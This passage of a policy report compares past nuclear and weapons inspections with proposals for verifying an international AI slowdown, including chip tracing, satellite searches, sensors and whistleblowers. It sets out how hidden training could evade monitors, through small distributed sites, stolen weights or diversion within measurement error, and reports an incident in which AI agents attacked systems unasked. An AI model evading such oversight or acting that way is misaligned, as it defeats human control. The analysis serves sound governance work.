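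Chemical analysis had exposed North Korea's false declaration within months. But North Korea could still block the visit that would have shown how much the declaration left out, and other governments preferred a freeze to a confrontation.

### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, Blix told the IAEA's board that inspectors needed to look for what governments had left out of their declarations. In 1993 the agency began a programme that it hoped to finish in two years. It took four and produced the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, traces the protocol to the agency's experience in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa had built six bombs in secret and dismantled them before opening its records to the agency.

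A state with a protocol must describe much more than its nuclear material, including its enrichment research, its factories for enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit the places it describes, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also go elsewhere to follow up questions, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency had shown in Iraq that these swipe samples work. Even after a thorough cleaning, a single particle can show how enriched the uranium was. The agency now also uses satellite images and information from governments.

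*Timeline Iraq* (Baute 2004), by the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, argues that if inspectors had had such powers, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is convincing for Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have entered undeclared buildings next to the declared ones. It is less convincing for Tarmiya, which was not on a declared site, because someone would first have had to give inspectors a reason to go there.

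Blix wanted inspectors to travel without visas, as chemical weapons inspectors do, but the negotiators dropped the idea. The larger weakness is that states can refuse the protocol. Iran signed one in 2003, applied it for about two years without ratifying it, then stopped. Syria and North Korea never had one in force.

### Natanz, Fordow, a ship and a reactor

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret site at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant. It is unclear whether the group found the site itself or learned of it from a foreign intelligence service. Iran replied that it had to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, which was a reasonable reading of its agreement at the time. But inspectors then took swipe samples containing enriched uranium that Iran could not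 explain, and in 2003 Iran admitted to years of undeclared experiments. Iran had misled the IAEA for 18 years, according to a Washington Institute review of Blix's account of the Iraq inspections. The agency later traced much of the highly enriched uranium to second-hand Pakistani equipment from a secret supplier, rather than to a hidden stock.

Western intelligence agencies found Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and watched it for some time before Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Iran probably did so because it had learned that they knew. Four days later the American, French and British leaders made the plant public. Iran again cited the 180-day rule, but in 2003 it had agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and the IAEA held that Iran could not withdraw from that agreement on its own.

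Libya bought its centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 American and British intelligence traced a shipment of parts to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had the ship diverted to Italy, where the parts were seized. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December. It had been discussing this with Britain since March, so the seizure may only have hastened the decision.

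Syria's reactor came to light through photographs that Israel reportedly obtained from a Syrian official early in 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September. Syria cleared the site and built over it, but inspectors found uranium particles there in 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

| Hidden work | Began about | Exposed | By | Years |
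|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | War, defector, inspectors | 9 |
| Iraq, biological weapons | 1985 | 1995 | Purchase records | 10 |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | Chemical samples | 3 |
| Iran, enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | Exile group | 17 |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1995 | 2003 | Intercepted ship | 8 |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs | 6 |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence | 3 |

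The average is eight years. It overstates how long the secrets lasted, since governments knew of Fordow, and perhaps Natanz, before the public did.

Exposure also led to different responses. Syria's reactor was destroyed within months of its discovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) reports that the Security Council demanded between 2006 and 2010 that Iran suspend enrichment, and that Iran ignored most of the demands. Iran accepted limits in 2015, thirteen years after the Natanz site was revealed. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025.

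### When inspectors found nothing

In Iraq in 2003, inspectors found no banned programme, but the American and British governments did not believe them. Inspections had stopped in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and resumed only in November 2002. Baute writes that during this gap people took every speculation at face value, including worst-case readings of vague intelligence. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's new head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that 247 inspections at 147 sites had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix, who was now in charge of the biological and chemical inspections, later said that his teams had visited dozens of sites suggested by intelligence agencies and found nothing illegal, the Austin Chronicle reported. The invasion began on 20 March.

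Iraq was disbelieved partly because it had accounted poorly for its old weapons. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of them instead of handing them over. It also claimed to have scrapped 89 missiles when it had scrapped 83, to hide that it was making its own engines. In 1995 missing growth media pointed to a real weapons programme, and in 2003 analysts wrongly took other gaps in Iraq's records as the same kind of evidence.

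Iraq's refusals to let inspectors into some buildings in the 1990s also counted against it. But Blix suspected that Iraq sometimes refused out of wounded pride, because certain inspectors had behaved very aggressively, or because Saddam Hussein feared that the inspectors were helping the United States find him.

As with the gene-splicing pause, finding nothing is strong evidence of absence only if the search was likely to find something. An official who was 80% sure that Iraq had banned weapons, and gave inspectors a 70% chance of finding them, should have cut his confidence to about 55% when they found nothing. If he gave them only a 10% chance, it should have fallen only to 78%. An official who already trusted the intelligence could therefore dismiss the inspections without making a logical error. His mistake would have been the 10% estimate, because inspectors were checking the sites that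 the intelligence identified, and finding nothing there also counted against the intelligence.

Inspectors were also careful not to claim too much. "You cannot prove the negative", Blix said. In 1993 the agency told governments that it had found nothing more in South Africa, and they considered the matter closed. In the late 1990s it reported much the same about Iraq's nuclear programme, but Washington wanted to keep the question open. Baute also blames poor publicity, since few officials in 2002 remembered technical reports from 1997.

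### How good the intelligence has been

Alex Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, compared American, British and German estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War with what governments were actually doing. By his count, American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while half of the East and West German estimates were wrong. He also found that since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had exaggerated it.

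*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build a bomb. It concluded that the United States had overestimated their progress much more often than it had underestimated it or judged it correctly, mainly for political reasons. Geoff Koch's *Weapons grade*, a magazine article on Montgomery's research, reports that the United States overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

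Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Bollfrass scored many separate estimates, a lot of which may have been easy, whereas Montgomery and Mount judged whole programmes in countries thought to want a bomb. An agency can also predict a country's bomb too early and still miss the building where the work is going on. Neither set of figures measures how many years passed before an agency noticed a programme.

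Inspections seem to help even when they cover only declared sites. Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence, though intelligence agencies did worse on larger programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a secret weapons programme is more likely to be noticed when a civil nuclear industry exists alongside it, partly because outsiders are already watching. Iraq doesn't fit either finding well, since the inspectors at Tuwaitha learned nothing. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race in which AI helps states to hide while detection improves only in steps, and find that detection alone may stop being enough. That result depends largely on the assumption that hiding improves faster.

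The political scientist Vipin Narang found that ten states had tried to build a bomb in secret and that only South Africa succeeded, according to a 2024 review from NDU Press. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The count also depends on which states are classed as hiders. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang separates hiders from states in "sheltered pursuit", which a great power protects. He puts Pakistan in the sheltered group because the United States needed its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, according to the Arms Control Association's review of the book. Pakistan also kept many secrets and got its bomb, so counting it as a hider would raise the success rate.

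Pakistan also shows why finding a programme is often not enough. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) reports on eight cases that historians and former officials studied together. They found that when the United States failed to act, it had rarely lacked timely intelligence. American agencies understood Pakistan's progress well and had considerable evidence that Israel was deceiving American inspectors. In both cases, presidents valued other aims more.

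Washington did act quickly against South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear programmes in the 1970s. Both countries depended on American protection, and officials had new reasons to care after India used American material in its first nuclear explosion in 1974 and Congress caught the State Department denying it. By the time North Korea's programme was well under way, officials believed they had no strong means left to stop it. Sokolski therefore wants governments to take small steps early, on uncertain evidence, before only drastic ones remain. That advice has been harder to follow since Iraq in 2003, because early warnings are also more likely to be wrong.

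## How a hidden AI project would be looked for

In Iran and Syria, inspectors found uranium particles that pointed to undeclared nuclear work. Training an AI model leaves no such residue. To find a secret AI project, other governments would have to look for the chips, electricity, buildings, skilled people and money it uses.

### What training needs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights a little each time. They measure the amount of calculation, known as compute, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Analysts usually count the specialised chips that do this work in "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second.

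Training frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, takes many of these chips. Figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) imply that developers trained the frontier models of 2025 on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Each input to a hidden AI project leaves evidence. A handful of companies make the chips, and their sales records show who bought them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, day and night. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the building needs large cooling equipment. Suppliers, banks and tax offices have records of the money. Few people have the skills to push the frontier forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands,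 so an intelligence agency might notice if a group of them left their jobs and stopped publishing.

### The MIRI proposal

How small a project monitors would have to find depends on the rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty to stop that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce these limits:

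- Owners must register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Developers must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for it. Inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Governments must prohibit research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify.

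The 10^24 FLOP limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute to train. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals with a fixed ban, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. The MIRI researchers defend their low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

The registration and training limits fit together reasonably well. Sixteen H100s that spend 40% of their capacity on useful calculation perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, they would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which the ban applies. The owner of a cluster just under the registration limit could therefore easily break the reporting rule, but not the ban.

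The first version of MIRI's registration rule measured clusters only by their speed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit, which requires owners to also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips, the amount on 16 H100s. The agreement already forbade training a large model across many small, unregistered sites, but an owner caught with one such site could have denied doing anything wrong. MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of this kind of cheating and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

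### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest input to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production. They also think nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complex.

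China complicates this plan because it makes some AI chips at home. Its government would be one of the parties under suspicion, so foreign inspectors would have to work inside the Chinese plants. The same would be true of factories in the United States.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI runs public trackers of who buys, owns and uses AI chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

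Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips, though it searched only public sources and only for large sites. Watching the famous companies would not be enough either, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

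Trade records help show where chips went. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The month before, Stewart (2026), in the same publication, described trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, enough to buy about 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price. It is encouraging that analysts found signs of smuggling without any right to inspect, but they found them after the chips had gone.

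New AI chip capacity is also doubling every nine months, and some critics of a search for old chips argue that newer ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right, since 100,000 hidden chips can train the same model however many registered ones exist elsewhere.

### Finding the buildings

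Satellites can search for data centres without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Joshua Clymer's computer program, which identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its test sample that drew more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four smaller ones.

The difference comes mainly from cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that usually serves a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site a tenth as powerful can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel.

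Smaller sites are also more numerous. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Inspectors visiting 1,000 sites a year would need at most 16 months for the first group and 10 to 30 years for the second, and more data centres would open in the meantime.

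Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, the largest drawing up to 500 megawatts. Another limit is that power companies hold the records, and a government running a secret project could order its power company not to share them.

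The 10,000-chip limit is uncertain because it rests on one openly published analysis with few small sites in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better with secret sources. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

### Checking the chips that are known

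Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. An owner could declare that they are answering customers' questions while they train a forbidden model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large projects, which they define as those using thousands of chips for months. Three of them use equipment:

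- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do.
- Devices attached to the cables could copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure things such as power use and show whether the chips are doing more than their owner has declared.

The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

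The sensor method works in two stages. First, inspectors repeat part of the declared work on computers they trust and check that the results match. If 1% of the steps in an owner's records are false, inspectors who repeat 300 steps chosen at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false step.

Then inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with the total estimated from the sensors, much as nuclear inspectors account for a plant's plutonium. In both cases, a small diversion can go unnoticed if it is within the measurement error. If the estimate for a site of 100,000 chips could be wrong by 5%, the owner might use up to 5,000 of them for undeclared work without creating a clear discrepancy. Baker and colleagues list better estimation methods among the unsolved problems. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same work, which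 makes the first step harder.

Owners have a legitimate reason to resist all this, since a rival's inspectors could steal their models, data or code. The usual answer is to let inspectors learn only whether the owner obeyed the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters, guarded by both sides, that would run the checks without revealing what they examined. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing a model's weights or data. She also proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

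Both sides would also need to trust the monitoring equipment. American companies design most AI chips, and the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on monitoring features that those companies had built in. Separate devices that both sides had inspected would be easier to accept, and engineers could attach them to chips already in use. These devices may therefore be the better choice, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

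The simplest method, which avoids these problems, is for inspectors to have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. This is cheap and hard to cheat, but the owner can't use the chips for anything.

### Inspectors and insiders

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff at laboratories and data centres could make a secret training run about as difficult as taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing. As a precedent, Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The airport comparison works for sites that inspectors already know about, but a secret project would be located elsewhere.

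To reach those sites, inspectors would need the right to demand entry at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members such a right, and the country concerned may not refuse. But no member has ever used it, so no one has seen how a powerful country would respond. Scher suggests that an international judge approved by the host country could authorise AI inspections, as a court issues a search warrant.

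Insiders may be the best source on a well-hidden project. The American financial regulator gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards for reporting secret AI work, along with anonymous reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families. Asylum matters most in countries where an informant's relatives could suffer for the report.

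The chance that an insider reports a hidden project depends on how many people know the secret. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year and decided independently, the probability of at least one report that year would be 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Real colleagues do not decide independently, particularly if a security service is watching them all. They may also not know enough to report anything, as in the Soviet biological programme, where most of the staff did not know the purpose of their work.

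Interviews could reach people who would never come forward on their own. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty are already allowed to question staff. Polygraphs would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher also suggests that high-risk companies submit regular statements that no forbidden research is under way, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. An employer who wanted to cheat would have to find several people willing to lie in writing.

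Legal protection for AI whistleblowers is still incomplete. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers as part of a law on the risks of automating AI research.

### What works now and what is still a design

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, concludes that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. Checking rules on AI work in data centres would take a few years of serious effort and large investments in equipment. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the equipment, and expect that cheaters could get round the devices in and around the chips until engineers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to start.

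*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers how the United States and China might share this work. The Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western AI experts together, published it on 24 November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues first ask how governments can turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Broadly, oversight includes inspectors and interviews, proof includes cryptographic records and repeated calculations, and infrastructure includes monitoring devices in chips and data centres.

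Shih and colleagues stress that the methods vary in maturity and that governments and companies would have to help test them. The team comes from both countries, which is useful because neither government is likely to accept monitoring that the other designed alone. But its members do not speak for their governments.

| Method | State at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through sales and trade data | Researchers do it now | About a fifth of chips have no named owner |
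| Searching satellite images | Researchers do it now | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers | Ready to start; precedent in finance | Depends on who knows and how loyal they are |
| Interviewing staff | Ready to start; precedent in chemical weapons | People can lie |
| Inspectors at data centres | Precedent in nuclear power | Covers only known sites |
| Following every new chip from the factory | Proposed | Needs access to factories in every producing country |
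| Repeating declared work and measuring power | Design with unsolved problems | Measurements are inexact |
| Monitoring data between chips | Design | Nobody has built and tested suitable devices |
| Recording activity inside chips | Some security features exist | Insecure, and depends on trusting the supplier |

Most of the unfinished methods are ones that would let honest owners keep using their chips with little intrusion. If governments signed an agreement tomorrow, they would have to keep inspectors present at all times or switch many chips off. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose giving inspectors constant physical access at first.

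The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China already require some self-reporting by developers, but that this does not replace outside checks. Self-reports would still be useful because inspectors need a declaration to compare with what they find.

### What the hidden chips could do

No search would find every chip. One member of the MIRI team has made a personal guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If the 20.2 million chips on Epoch AI's list were each worth one H100, the authorities would have to account for 97.5% of them to keep the hidden stock down to 500,000, and 99.95% to keep it down to 10,000. The hidden stock would shrink over time as chips broke and inspectors found more, but nobody has a good estimate of how long the chips last.

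To see what a hidden stock could achieve, divide the size of a training run by the speed of the chips:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Each chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 10,000 chips would then take 10^27 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4), or 250 million seconds, which is about eight years. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about half as much compute.

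| Hidden chips | Power | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Time for a run the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 8 years | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 10 months | 5 months |
| 500,000 | 500 megawatts | 2 months | 1 month |

These times are for one successful run on chips working as a single cluster. A real project would also need compute for experiments and failed attempts, so it would take longer.

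Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would need four years to complete one.

But a cheater would not have to match the pace of an unrestricted race. Under the MIRI agreement, nobody could legally train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, an amount that 10,000 hidden chips would pass in three days. To gain much, the cheater would have to train a model better than those from before the agreement, which everyone could still use.

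Larger projects are easier to find but finish sooner. At the 3% monthly chance of discovery used in earlier examples, the eight-year project would have a 94% chance of being found before it finished. To have the same chance of catching the shorter projects, monitors would need a monthly chance of 26% for 100,000 chips and 78% for 500,000. That may be possible for a site drawing 500 megawatts, as much as the largest American cryptocurrency mine. A site of around 100,000 chips is more worrying because it could finish within a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide it. Monitors would also have time to find the project while the cheater was collecting chips and building the site, when it would be exposed to suppliers and construction workers.

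### Better algorithms and small experiments

The calculation assumes that training does not become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year because researchers find better algorithms. After three years, a model that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take a twenty-seventh as much, and 10,000 hidden chips could train it in three and a half months instead of eight years. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own.

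Limits on chips would do little to stop this research. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two openly published families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing power each team had used. About half of them needed no more than eight H100s. About two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s, so their inventors would not have had to register their chips under the MIRI agreement. Nine used almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be proven without a full training run.

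The study understates how much computing power research needs, for several reasons. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not the ideas that failed. He left out later tests in much larger models, where many innovations stop working. He also looked only at the first stage of training and only at open models, although the richest companies may do their most expensive research in private. The requirements are also rising, and Barnett calculates that the typical innovation could need around 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trends continue. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more carefully.

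Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. A secret team could therefore test new ideas on a cluster that small with almost no risk that satellites or power records would expose the work, but it would have trouble confirming that the ideas worked at scale. If it tested them on registered chips, inspectors might notice methods not on the approved list.

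This is why the MIRI agreement restricts research as well as chips. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, including auditors inside AI companies, AI programs that review researchers' code, and sting operations against people willing to join a secret project. Some are intrusive, and Scher concedes that some may be undesirable. The restrictions would also be hard to define, since the same experiment might help develop both a medical product and a more capable general model.

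Scher speculates that making the research a crime would by itself cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of today's yearly rate, three years of research would shorten the 10,000-chip run only from eight years to just under six. Nobody knows whether progress would slow that much, especially if the most capable researchers were the ones who carried on.

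### Stolen models and automated research

Stealing a model lets a cheater skip training, the most visible part of the project. A model's weights are a file, and copying them leaves the original in place. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so chip tracking and satellites would be unlikely to expose the theft. The best protection is good security at the companies that hold the most capable models. Inspections could weaken that security if they gave more people access to the weights.

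Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone trains a model that would be dangerous merely to run. They argue that after that point governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require much more invasive measures. The measures they list include two ways to monitor use on registered chips: checking what models produce for signs of forbidden research, and allowing chips to run only approved models. Both would raise serious privacy problems for ordinary customers.

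AI systems that do research would weaken several of the other methods too. AI companies are working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project could then need far fewer specialists, so intelligence agencies would have fewer people to watch and fewer insiders could report the project. Copies of an AI system are also harder to detect than people, particularly if the system is small enough to run on ordinary computers.

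If AI systems do the research, monitors could watch it more closely, because surveilling an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveilling a person. Inspectors could read everything an AI system did on registered chips, but they would have to find any hidden chips before they could monitor the work on them.

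## The 2026 calls for a verified AI slowdown, and which past lessons apply

In 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI asked for its development to slow down. But no company or government wanted to hold back while a rival carried on in secret, the same difficulty that had kept Kennedy and Khrushchev from banning underground nuclear tests.

### The statements

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. They warned that AI systems might come to design their own successors, and thought a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to happen, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on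 the same terms, including what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Favaro and Clark saw detection as the hard part, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever continued in secret could take the lead.

Missile silos are relatively easy to verify because satellites can count them. A large data centre would also be hard to hide, but its purpose, like a vaccine factory's, is harder to see from outside.

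*Pacing the Frontier* was signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools they said the world lacked for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee, and that companies in democratic countries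 agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

By November outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits that would keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", a less favorable view of a pause than his company had taken in June.

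A speed limit would be harder to verify than a moratorium. From November 1958, a Soviet nuclear explosion of any size would have broken the Soviet promise not to test. Under Amodei's plan, companies would go on training models, so finding a training run would not by itself show a violation. Inspectors would also need to know how large the run was, how much AI had contributed to designing it, and how capable the model was likely to be.

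### The talks with China

The United States and China began to discuss AI while these statements appeared. When President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

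Neither meeting produced a published way of checking anything. A hotline may help in an emergency, but it depends on the honesty of the government that had the accident. In 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union directly about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government falsely blamed contaminated meat.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

American opponents of a slowdown think China would cheat. Leavy (2026), in the UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had posted that week about the importance of winning. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue the case at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect American courts to enforce any treaty on American companies, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind in advanced models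 and in the chips to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down.

They add that nobody could verify a limit, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing email without any change that an inspector could see. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible.

The two halves of this argument are in tension. Denying China chips requires governments to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg report that enforcement leaks. Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly went to a false destination, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can trace chips well enough to withhold them, they can use much of the same evidence to check a limit on training. Dodge and Hochberg also note that other governments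 knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective, which points to a different weakness, the failure to act on evidence.

Their argument about who gains is stronger. A limit on the pace of frontier development slows the leader first, and a follower can use the time to catch up without breaking any rule.

China could make the opposite objection. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and he would keep the export controls that restrict China's supply of chips. To Beijing, that could look like a request to accept second place and let foreigners check that it stays there. How justified either complaint is depends on the terms. A speed limit without export controls would favour China, while a cap on computing power with export controls would favour the United States.

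Karpf raises a domestic version of the same suspicion. He agrees that competition between barely regulated companies is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. He doubts the industry should police itself.

### AI beside the earlier cases

The last two rows of this table describe projects that nobody is known to have carried out, and their figures are rough estimates.

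| Case | Physical traces | Permitted work it resembles | People involved | Time from cheating to advantage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet return to nuclear testing, 1961 | Strong for explosions, ambiguous for preparations | Keeping a test site ready | Unknown | Under two months from order to first test, years to a lead | American tests in the air after eight months |
| Insulin gene at San Francisco, 1977 | Almost none | The same experiment with an approved vector | One laboratory | Weeks | Inquiries without a penalty |
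| Soviet biological weapons | Few, apart from one accident | Vaccines, medicines, defence against disease | About 65,000 | More than a decade | Private protest, 15 years after the breach |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Large buildings, power supply, uranium particles | Civil nuclear research | About 27,000 | About a decade | Forced dismantling after a war |
| Hidden AI training on 100,000 chips | Chip purchases, 100 megawatts of power and heat | Commercial AI | Probably hundreds | About ten months | Untested |
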